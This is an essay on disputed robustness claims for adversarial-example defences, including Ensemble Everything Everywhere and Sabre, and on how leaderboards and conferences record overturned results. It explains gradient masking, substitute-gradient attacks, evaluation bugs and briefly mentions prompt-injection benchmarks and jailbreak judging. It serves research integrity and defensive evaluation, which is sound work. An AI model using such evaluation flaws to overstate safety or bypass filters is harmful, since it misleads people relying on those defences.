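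It makes sense to keep such a script separate from the attack. The faulty code already checked the size of the change, and every round passed. A second check that used the same starting picture would have passed too. A script that uses nothing from the rounds and compares the finished picture with the photograph in the test set can't have this error.

### Two models under one name

The corrected figures didn't settle the dispute, because the two sides were testing different models:

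| Date | Tester | Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Fort and Lakshminarayanan | ResNet152, the model in their paper | 72% | 48% |
| November 2024 | Jie Zhang and colleagues, with the bug | The model in the public code | Near zero | Near zero |
| January 2025 | Fort | ResNet152, using all 54 layers | Not reported | Above 20%, preliminary |
| February 2025 | Jie Zhang and colleagues, corrected | The model in the public code | 11% | 14% |

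The attackers used the official code because it was the version of the defence that outsiders could run. Fort objected that this code was only a quick public demonstration and that his 54-layer model was much stronger. When he attacked that model with a correctly bounded adaptive attack, his preliminary result was a robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100.

Both figures can be correct, since a larger model may resist attacks somewhat better, but neither supports the original claim. Fort's own attack appears to have cut his stronger model's 48% by more than half, and a better attack could lower it further.

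Defenders are also partly responsible for the disagreement. The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues asks authors to release the same model they tested. When they release a smaller one, they can answer any attack on it by saying that the model they tested is better, and nobody else can check.

Fort calls the remaining robustness "non-trivial", while the attackers' title still says the defence "Is Not Robust". An undefended classifier would score close to zero, so 11% or 14% is an improvement. But the original claim put the defence among the best in the world, and the corrected CIFAR-10 figure would put it far below them.

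### Should people judge the altered pictures?

Fort also questioned what counts as a successful attack. During a lecture at the Swiss university EPFL in November 2024, he showed the audience two pictures, altered within the 8/255 bound, that had fooled his model. The model mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. Most of the audience made the same mistakes when given a short list of labels.

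If the altered picture of the house really looks like a road, "road" is a reasonable answer, and counting it as a failure understates the classifier's robustness. Researchers chose the 8/255 bound to prevent such changes, but Fort's two pictures suggest that the bound sometimes allows them in tiny photographs, which can be hard to recognise even unaltered.

Two pictures are too few to show how often this happens. Fort doesn't report how the audience labelled the unaltered versions, and a short list makes it easier to guess the wrong label the attacker intended. For this to account for the whole fall from 48% to about 20%, people would have to agree with the model's new answer on roughly 28 of every 100 test pictures. A researcher could check this by showing people a few hundred attacked pictures and as many originals.

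A new way of counting would also have to apply to every defence. Other models on the leaderboard presumably make some of these understandable mistakes, so their scores would rise too. Authors can't claim a top-three place under the ordinary rule and then use a more generous one to excuse the failures that a stronger attack finds.

### Sabre and the impossible number

The other dispute began a few months earlier. Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras (2024), filters a picture to remove an attacker's changes and reconstructs it before classifying it. IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, accepted the paper for its May 2024 meeting.

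In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) noticed that one of the defence paper's results couldn't be true. The defence paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), against an attacker who could change every pixel by 0.5. That attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, so no defence can do better than guessing among the ten digits, which gives about 10% accuracy. Carlini and colleagues had made this point in their 2019 checklist, and a reviewer could have applied it without running any code.

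The paper also reported an accuracy of 94% under attack but only 83% with no attack. An attacker can always leave the picture unchanged, so robust accuracy can't be above 83%, and the attack used was less effective than no attack. Diallo and Patras explained that their defence removes noise from the input, which improves accuracy. That may well be true of the pictures they tested, since a filter designed for noisy pictures could do worse on clean ones, but it doesn't raise the limit on robust accuracy.

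Carlini found the cause in the test code. When a step in a defence, such as rounding, has no useful gradient, attackers can run the real step to compute the model's answer and substitute a simpler step when computing the gradient. Sabre's test code did this for its filter, even though the filter already had a useful gradient, so the attack replaced an accurate gradient with an inaccurate one. When Carlini changed the one line responsible, Sabre's accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

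### Fixes that weren't in the paper

Diallo and Patras replied that the code they had released was incomplete and sent a new version. Carlini didn't object to that in itself, because authors often introduce errors when tidying code for release. But the new version contained a component that the paper had never described. The authors said they had left it out of the paper because they lacked space and it wasn't fundamental to their method.

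Carlini answered that the two explanations can't both be right. If Sabre works without the component, the original code should have withstood his attack. If Sabre needs the component, the paper should have described it.

The line of code he published rounds every pixel to a number of decimal places that depends on a setting for the size of the perturbation. For the usual MNIST bound of 0.3, the formula gives zero decimal places, so each pixel becomes either black or white. If an attacker lightens a black pixel to 0.3, rounding returns it to 0. An attack can only flip pixels that started between 0.2 and 0.8, and in a handwritten digit those are mostly at the edges of the strokes. Rounding would therefore undo most of an attack on MNIST by itself, which makes it hard to see as a minor detail.

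It helps much less on photographs. At a bound of 8/255, or about 0.031, the formula rounds to one decimal place. A pixel value changes its rounded result if it lies within 0.031 of a boundary, and boundaries are 0.1 apart, so for evenly spread values the share that an attacker can move is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.031}{0.1} \approx 63\%.$$

Each of those values then jumps by a full 0.1, three times as far as the attacker could have moved it directly.

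The new version had a bug as well. An attacker needs the substitute gradient for steps like rounding, and this time the test code left it out. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and the defence failed.

Carlini sent this second attack to the authors in March. They replied that the fix was still incomplete and needed further adjustment for CIFAR-10. He emailed them six times over six weeks to ask for the code, a description, or the place in the paper that mentioned the change, but received none of these. He also asked the conference's programme chairs for help, which led to several exchanges but no new information. On 6 May, two weeks before the conference, he published his account.

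The Sabre authors sent more code three weeks later. It changed about 300 lines, none of them described in their paper, and Carlini broke it by disabling one line during the attack. He gives the details in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024, last revised in July), where he also printed their reply in their own words, followed by his answer, so that readers could compare the two.

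Most of what is public about this dispute comes from Carlini, who was openly frustrated. He says people he respects tried to persuade him not to publish. But his main points don't depend on trusting his account of the emails. The grey-square argument relies only on the paper's own graph, and anyone with the authors' code could make the one-line changes and see the result.

### Correcting the number

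The researchers who attacked Ensemble Everything Everywhere handled their own error well. They admitted it within days, replaced the wrong figures and put a notice of the correction at the start of the paper, before the results. Anyone who had cited the November version could see immediately that the numbers had changed and why.

A good correction gives the old figure as well as the new one. Otherwise, a reader who remembers "near zero" and now finds 14% may think two groups disagree. The correction should also explain whether the conclusion has changed. Here it hasn't, because a defence that falls from 62% to 11% is still far weaker than its authors claimed.

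The weak point was that the corrected paper came out about two months after Tramèr's apology, which most readers of the paper would never have seen. Running new experiments takes time, but authors who learn that a published figure is wrong could immediately add a one-sentence warning to the abstract and supply the new figure when they have it.

Old figures also remain on other pages. In December 2025, the abstract of *Ensemble everything everywhere* on the NeurIPS website still gave 72% and 48%, with no mention of any later test, including Fort's own. Those percentages accurately record what AutoAttack measured, but they would mislead a reader who wants to know how robust the model is. A link to the later papers would have prevented that. Meta-SecAlign's designers similarly corrected their paper but not the model's download page.

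### Disputing the attack

Authors are entitled to dispute an attack, and Fort's case is a good argument for doing so. If he had accepted the November result, a wrong number would have stayed in the literature, perhaps for years. His objection was easy to check because he identified the faulty step and reported the size of the change after each round.

Some objections are much harder to test than others. Anyone with the original and perturbed inputs can check whether an attack exceeds the perturbation bound by subtracting one from the other. The objection that the attackers used the wrong model can be settled only if the authors release the right one. Whether a real attacker would use the attack is a matter of judgement, and it is too late to raise this objection if the original paper's threat model allowed the attack.

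An author who shows that an attack was faulty should also report the figure a corrected attack would give. Otherwise readers may conclude that the original figure stands. Fort acknowledged that correctly bounded attacks do some damage and gave his own lower figure, though it was preliminary and covered only one dataset. He would have helped readers more by releasing the 54-layer model so that the other side could test it.

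A correct objection may restore only a small part of the claimed robustness. Fixing the attackers' bug raised the measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from almost nothing to 11%, still 51 points below the claimed 62%.

### Changing the defence

When an attack succeeds, repairing the defence is often the most useful thing its designers can do. But giving the repaired version the old name and robustness figure is misleading, because that figure was measured on the original code and the repaired version is a new claim that nobody has tested yet.

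Testing the new version against the attack that prompted the change isn't enough, because that attack is now static: it was designed for the old version. A patch can stop it without fixing the underlying weakness, as happened with each new version of Sabre. Someone who has read the new code and tries to get around it is best able to show this. The Glaze team also responded to an attack with a new version. It at least numbered that version and announced it publicly, although it published sample images instead of a success rate.

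Readers need to know which version produced each result, what has changed, and who has attacked the new version and how hard. If the designers say a component was part of the defence all along, they should be able to show the dated code that produced the published figures. Such code would have quickly settled the argument over Sabre's rounding step.

Peer review doesn't cover the rounding either. The S&P reviewers accepted a paper that didn't mention it, so they couldn't have judged whether it was a good idea, or noticed that a defence which turns handwritten digits black and white might owe its success to MNIST.

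Designers can change a few lines of a defence in an hour and ask for another evaluation, while the attacker has to understand each new version from the beginning. After the third version of Sabre, Carlini wrote that he was tired of it and had nothing new to learn from it. It seems fair for those who change a defence to carry out the next serious attack on it themselves and publish the result. Outsiders can then decide whether to try a stronger attack.

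### Saying nothing

Saying nothing is the easiest response and probably the most common. Months after Nasr and colleagues had beaten twelve language-model defences, the public pages for five of them still didn't mention the results. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the authors disagree with an attack, haven't heard of it, or have moved on to other work.

When a new attack lowers a defence's reported robustness, its authors can add one sentence to the repository, such as "A later paper reports 11% for this model; we have not checked it." This takes a few minutes and doesn't commit them to anything further. They don't owe every critic a debate, and a researcher who has left the field can't be expected to rerun experiments whenever somebody finds a new attack.

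The Sabre authors answered Carlini and eventually sent code, but for six weeks they maintained that a fix existed while nobody outside could examine it. For readers this is worse than no answer, because it suggests that the attack is out of date without letting them check. Authors who need more time could say that the published version is broken and that they are working on a new one, both of which would have been true of Sabre in April 2024.

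Someone who gets no reply still has to decide when to publish. Six weeks is less than the 90 days that Carlini and his colleagues gave OpenAI in another case, but OpenAI had a product to repair and users to protect in the meantime. There is little reason to wait when few people have installed an academic defence, and in this case the conference was about to present the claim to a large audience.

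### Mistakes in attack papers

Errors in defence papers make models look too robust, while errors in attack papers make them look too weak. An error in an attack paper can persist because researchers treat the lowest reported figure as the best estimate of a model's robust accuracy. If an invalid attack produced that figure, it replaces the correct ones, and further correct tests can't raise it until somebody notices the error.

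Researchers may also be less suspicious of a successful attack, because so many defences have failed that people expect the next one to fail too. Some of the most experienced people in the field wrote the November paper, including Carlini, who had broken more than 30 published defences. They still made a common programming mistake, and they noticed it only after someone with a strong reason to doubt the result had read their code.

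Fortunately, an attack on an image classifier is much easier to verify than a defence. The attackers can publish the altered pictures, and anyone can subtract the originals, confirm that no value differs by more than 8, and run the model. All 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10 take up only about 31 megabytes:

$$10{,}000 \times 32 \times 32 \times 3 \text{ bytes} \approx 31 \text{ MB}.$$

For a defence that behaves randomly, such as Ensemble Everything Everywhere, evaluators should run each adversarial image many times and report how often it fools the model. Otherwise, a single lucky run would count as a successful attack.

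Attackers can also send their code to the defence's authors before publishing. The authors know what the defence is supposed to do and have the most reason to look for a mistake. Fort found this one within about three weeks of publication. A short private exchange beforehand might have prevented a public dispute about a number that neither side now defends.

Attacks on language models are harder to check, because there is usually no perturbation bound to measure. The corresponding mistake is to count a failed attack as a success. In the jailbreak experiments by Ehghaghi and colleagues, for example, an automated judge scored a harmless answer about sharing open-source software as a success. Publishing every successful jailbreak would let others find such errors, but it would also give readers working attacks. Attackers can instead show the full transcripts to the defence's authors or to an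 independent group, and publish how many of the successes a person confirmed.

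## What do conferences and leaderboards do when a result is overturned?

If a defence's designers don't correct its robustness figure, readers depend on whoever keeps the public record to do so, such as a leaderboard's organisers or the conference that published the paper. RobustBench, the leaderboard for image classifiers, routinely updates its figures. The big machine-learning conferences mostly let authors revise a paper for a short time and then treat it as finished.

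### How RobustBench keeps a figure current

An earlier site, RobustML, listed defences alongside test results sent in by outsiders. According to Croce and colleagues, outsiders didn't send results often enough to keep the site up to date, so RobustBench's organisers produce the basic figure themselves. Designers submit a model and a public paper, and the organisers run AutoAttack on the model. Designers who haven't yet shared the model can report their own AutoAttack result, but the organisers mark it as unverified and may remove it later.

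RobustBench's organisers want the best known robust accuracy for every model, so they invite better attacks and adaptive evaluations. Anyone can propose a lower figure through a form in the project's code repository. The leaderboard shows the best known robust accuracy in its own column beside the AutoAttack result, and a note under the paper's title names the attack behind any lower figure. Models are ranked by best known robust accuracy, so a successful attack can lower a model's rank.

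Another column flags models whose robustness AutoAttack may have overestimated. AutoAttack raises the flag when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points compared with the gradient-based attacks (more than 20 extra failures on 10,000 test pictures). Even a small extra drop is a sign of gradient masking. But a defence that also makes Square Attack overestimate robustness won't be flagged, and the column reads "Unknown" for 32 of the 99 models in the April 2026 table.

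That table, for CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255, contains 98 defended models and one undefended one. For 16 of the defended models, RobustBench gives a best known figure below the AutoAttack figure. In 12 of these, the lower figure came from the designers' own evaluation and the difference was under 0.4 points. In the other four, the difference was between 2.2 and 11.1 points. The two figures are equal for the remaining 82, either because it is hard to find a stronger attack than AutoAttack or because nobody has reported a serious attempt.

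### Gains that a stronger attack reversed

Three of the four large corrections concern a component added to a model already on the leaderboard. The same table lists the original model's score, so readers can see whether the component still helps after the correction.

MeanSparse modifies an adversarially trained model to replace internal values close to their average with the average itself, which should remove small disturbances. Under AutoAttack, it raised the robust accuracy of the leaderboard's strongest model from 73.71% to 75.28%, which would have put it first. But removing small differences also gives an attacker a poor gradient to follow. An attack that used a substitute gradient for this step lowered the modified model's robust accuracy to 73.10%.

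Another defence passes a model's features through a neural ODE, a block governed by a differential equation. Its solutions settle at stable points, so the effect of a small change to the picture should die out. The designers started from the RobustBench leader of 2021, and their version had 71.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than all but four of the AutoAttack figures in the April 2026 table. Many pictures designed to fool the original model also fooled the new version, and adding them to the AutoAttack test corrected its robust accuracy to 64.20%. Keller Jordan tested CrossMax in a similar way.

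| Addition | AutoAttack | Best known | Original model, best known | Apparent gain (points) | Gain after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the strongest model | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% | +1.57 | −0.61 |
| MeanSparse, on another strong model | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% | +1.01 | −2.13 |
| Neural ODE, on the 2021 leader | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% | +4.72 | −2.36 |

All three gains became losses. To see why this can happen so easily, let $R_m$ and $R_b$ be the true robust accuracies of the modified and original models, and $o_m$ and $o_b$ the amounts by which the measured figures $\hat R_m$ and $\hat R_b$ overstate them. Then

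$$\hat R_m - \hat R_b = (R_m - R_b) + (o_m - o_b).$$

A component that only makes attacks harder to run increases $o_m$, and in the table this looks like a real gain. For MeanSparse on the strongest model, the later attack showed that $o_m$ had been at least 2.18 points, more than the whole apparent gain of 1.57.

The AutoAttack result is no longer evidence that MeanSparse helps, but the corrected figures don't prove that it makes the model worse. Both figures are still upper bounds, and the original model may not have faced an equally determined attacker. The remaining difference of 0.61 points is only 61 pictures out of 10,000.

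The fourth large correction concerns k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had done much better than the gradient-based attacks, so they ran it with 30 random restarts instead of one, and the figure fell to 7.40%. This case led them to add the flag. The correction took little work, since they only had to run an existing tool for longer.

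The note on this entry includes an even lower result, 0.16%, from an adaptive attack on a different model with the same defence. The organisers don't enter it as the best known figure because each row describes one particular model. With a row like this for Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the two sides would at least have known which model they were arguing about.

The notes name the attack but mostly omit who ran it, when, and with what budget, so readers can't tell whether a model has survived years of serious attacks or hasn't been seriously attacked since its paper came out.

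### Which defences RobustBench excludes

The three kinds of defence that RobustBench excludes each make AutoAttack unreliable for a different reason:

- Some defences have zero gradients almost everywhere, for example because they round their inputs. An attacker has to invent a substitute suited to that defence, and nobody can standardise this.
- Random defences need another definition of robust accuracy. Attackers usually average the gradient over many runs, but this isn't always enough.
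- Some defences solve an optimisation problem for every input. Computing a gradient through that process is difficult or very expensive, so attackers usually have to combine several hand-made objectives.

Croce and colleagues argue that the defences they exclude often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. They acknowledge that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard and promise to drop them if somebody finds a reliable standard test. Until then, they would rather leave some defences out than publish doubtful figures for them.

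RobustBench's rules are sensible, but they exclude many of the defences that most need an independent test. Ensemble Everything Everywhere adds random noise and the second version of Sabre rounds pixels, so neither would qualify. Fort and Lakshminarayanan could still compare their figure with those of the top three models on the leaderboard. Readers should be wary of such a comparison when RobustBench doesn't accept that kind of defence.

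### Could a language-model benchmark do the same?

The best-known tests of prompt injection, AgentDojo and Gray Swan's benchmark, are not meant to report the worst result anyone has achieved against a particular defence. AgentDojo comes with a fixed injection, so a defence's score doesn't change when somebody invents a better attack. Gray Swan adds new injections to its benchmark, which keeps it more current, but replays the same collection against every model.

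Croce and colleagues expected their design to carry over to language, and much of it would for defences that people can download. The highest known attack success rate would replace best known robust accuracy. For instance, an entry for PIGuard protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro could list a success rate of 0% for AgentDojo's static attack and 71% for the strongest attack so far. A note would add that the strongest attack was a search with up to 800 queries per case, and that the attacker could see the filter's confidence score.

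The note would matter more on a language-model leaderboard than on RobustBench, because attack success rates usually rise with the number of attempts. Without a limit on attempts, the highest known rate would approach 100% for almost every defence, and the ranking would mean little. The leaderboard would need separate records for, say, 1, 100 and 10,000 attempts.

RobustBench can keep a copy of each classifier and test it again years later, but this is harder with commercial systems. By the time an outsider finds a better attack on a company's model, the company may have changed its filters or withdrawn the model. Organisers would have to date each result and close the entry when the system changes.

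### Wrong results and overtaken results

A conference that wants to correct its record has to decide whether the paper was already wrong when it was published. The Sabre paper was, because one of its accuracy figures was impossible, and a reviewer could have noticed this.

Other papers are accurate but out of date. Suppose a team tried every relevant attack known in 2024, described them all, and reported that its model kept 60% accuracy. If somebody invents a better attack in 2026, the reported result is still true for the attacks the team tried. Retracting the paper would punish the team for honest work, but leaving it unmarked would mislead anyone who relies on the defence, so readers need a dated link to the new result.

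Many broken defences fall between these two cases. DUCAT's figure under AutoAttack was a real measurement, but a reviewer who knew how its dummy labels worked could have asked for an attack that accounted for them. The conclusion needs correcting, but the paper can keep the number. A fair test is whether a careful reviewer could have asked for the missing attack, given the tools available at the time. This is easier to judge for papers since 2019, because the checklist for designers by Carlini and colleagues already includes adaptive attacks.

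### What the conferences' rules allow

NeurIPS lets authors make minor changes for a short time after the conference. It can also revoke a paper's publication status for violations of its code of ethics. NeurIPS's *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024) defines falsification as intentional misrepresentation and provides for penalties such as warnings and bans. These rules could apply to someone who invented a robustness figure, but they don't fit designers who made an honest mistake, still less those whose defence was broken by a later attack.

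ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* explicitly covers honest errors. Authors who discover a significant error before the final version appears must tell the programme chairs and either correct or retract the paper. In 2026, ICML also let authors revise their papers after the conference until a deadline, when the latest version went into the proceedings, so authors who learned of a successful attack at the conference could have added it to their papers. The duty to report an error ends at publication, and most serious attacks come later.

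Authors can still seek to correct an ICML paper after it is published. PMLR, which publishes ICML's proceedings, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that anyone may propose a fix for an obvious typing error, but changing the paper itself requires the volume editor's permission. The proceedings are on GitHub, which records every change. In 2025, ICML also allowed authors to retract an accepted paper after the deadline for final versions.

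ICLR lets outsiders comment on submissions before it decides which to accept. For the 2027 conference, any logged-in reader could comment publicly, under their own name, between 29 October and 11 November 2026. Somebody who broke a defence within those two weeks could tell the reviewers in time, but two weeks is a short time to break a defence. ICLR also warns authors that they can't delete or modify their submissions, so a flawed version at least stays available for others to examine.

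The clearest rules come from a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). Its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* allow the editors to retract a paper whose findings are wrong "due to misconduct or honest error", and the editors attach a notice to the paper's page. For smaller corrections, authors describe any significant change in a section called "Post-Publication Changes". The editors announce the change in a public comment, and all earlier versions remain visible.

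TMLR's retraction rule would cover Sabre's impossible figure, but not a paper whose defence was well tested and later broken, since that paper's findings were correct. Its authors could ask to add the new result under "Post-Publication Changes", but TMLR allows revisions only in exceptional circumstances and may decide that the new material belongs in a separate paper.

The publisher can also prevent corrections. *IEEE's refusal to issue corrections* (2020) describes researchers who asked IEEE to correct an error in their paper in its online library. After a month and a half, IEEE replied that it didn't allow corrections within the published PDF. This was a single case, and IEEE may have changed its practice since. But Sabre was published at IEEE S&P, an IEEE conference, and under such a policy even willing authors couldn't have corrected the published paper.

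The ACL Anthology, the main archive of conference papers in language research, lets people request a revision or an erratum through a public form, with the new PDF attached (*Requesting Corrections*). For a revision, they also write a short, neutral summary of the changes, which the archive publishes. The complete conference volumes keep the original text, and the archive can't control what search engines display, but a reader who opens the paper's page can learn that something has changed and why. ACM, which publishes many computing conferences, also has a formal policy on corrections and retractions.

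### New versions of a preprint

Most of these papers also appear on arXiv, a public site where researchers post papers without peer review. Authors can replace a paper there at any time, and the site keeps every earlier version with its date. The researchers who attacked Ensemble Everything Everywhere and the designers of Meta-SecAlign both corrected their papers this way.

Revising the preprint works well for an author who wants to correct something quickly. It does little for people who read the published version, because the conference's copy doesn't change. People who have already downloaded the first preprint won't hear about the revision either.

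Only its authors can replace a preprint, so arXiv's versions help least when a defence's designers don't respond. Anyone who breaks the defence can post a separate paper, but readers of the original won't necessarily find it. Once a conference has accepted an attack paper, it could solve much of this by linking to that paper from the page of each defence the paper breaks, with the date and the new figure. The conference wouldn't need the designers' consent or have to judge whether they had made a mistake.

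### A proposal for a refutations track

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) go further in *Position*, proposing that conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR open a "Refutations and Critiques" track for papers that challenge published work, with the same prestige as the other tracks. They argue that the largest conferences generally can't attach corrections to a paper or make its authors withdraw it, and that better reviewing won't prevent the errors. NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, about ten times as many as a decade earlier, and reviewers have only a few weeks.

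Critics now mostly turn to blogs and social media, where nobody checks their claims and the loudest critics may prevail. Formal critiques often attract few readers. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a reply to a famous paper on adversarial examples. The reply, published in the online journal *Distill*, has 2% as many citations as the original. Replies normally have fewer, so the figure alone doesn't show that people overlooked it. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that much of their evidence is anecdotal because hardly anyone has studied the subject.

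The track's reviewers would check whether the critics had contacted the original authors, who would also take part in the review. The track might have to drop anonymity, since the evidence may include public exchanges on GitHub. Submissions would have to be rigorous, constructive and about something central to the original paper. The conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticises.

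Critics also need a definite claim to refute. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Carlini's complaint about InstaHide, an algorithm whose designers called it private without defining what that meant. Without a definition, an attack can't disprove the claim, and the same is true of a robustness claim without a threat model.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider three objections to their proposal, one of which is that conferences already accept good refutations in their main tracks. This is truer of robustness than of most subjects. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published their retest at ICML, and Nasr and colleagues presented theirs at USENIX Security, but both teams broke many defences at once. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to a paper that refutes a single result, unless they already care about that result.

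Another objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile papers. Schaeffer and colleagues would reject papers that quibble over details or attack people, and would judge each submission partly by the influence of the work it criticises. This would keep the track manageable but exclude most broken defences, because few people use or cite them. A row on a leaderboard or a note on the defence paper's page would be a more realistic way to record that these defences were broken.

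The third objection is that a refutation may itself be wrong. Their example is the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which had a mistake in the size of the change. They answer that the track would need strict review, possibly with several exchanges between the two sides. Such review might well have caught the mistake, since Fort found it after reading the attackers' code.

### What NeurIPS has adopted

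NeurIPS has since opened an official track for a related kind of work, repeating published experiments and reporting what happened. It announced in *MLRC 2026* that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau started in 2018 for this purpose, would be part of NeurIPS 2026. The challenge had never had a dedicated track at a major machine-learning conference before. The organisers value careful failures to reproduce a result as highly as confirmations.

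NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires that TMLR accept a paper first. The paper remains a TMLR publication and does not join the NeurIPS proceedings. The call is limited to papers examining work published since 2025 at top machine-learning conferences and journals, which excludes older defences such as Circuit Breakers and Sabre, both from 2024.

Reproducing a defence's published result is also different from attacking the defence. Somebody who downloads a weak defence and repeats its designers' test may get exactly the figure they published, and correctly report that the result is reproducible. The weakness appears only when the tester changes the attack. The track does cover the "generalizability" of published claims, which could reasonably include a study that tries stronger attacks. NeurIPS also has a "Negative Results" category for papers in its main track, and expects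 reviewers to hold them to a high standard.

Neither option fully replaces the proposed track, in which the conference would link each refutation to the original paper. A researcher can now present a failed reproduction to a large audience at NeurIPS, but someone who later opens the original paper may still see only the old result.
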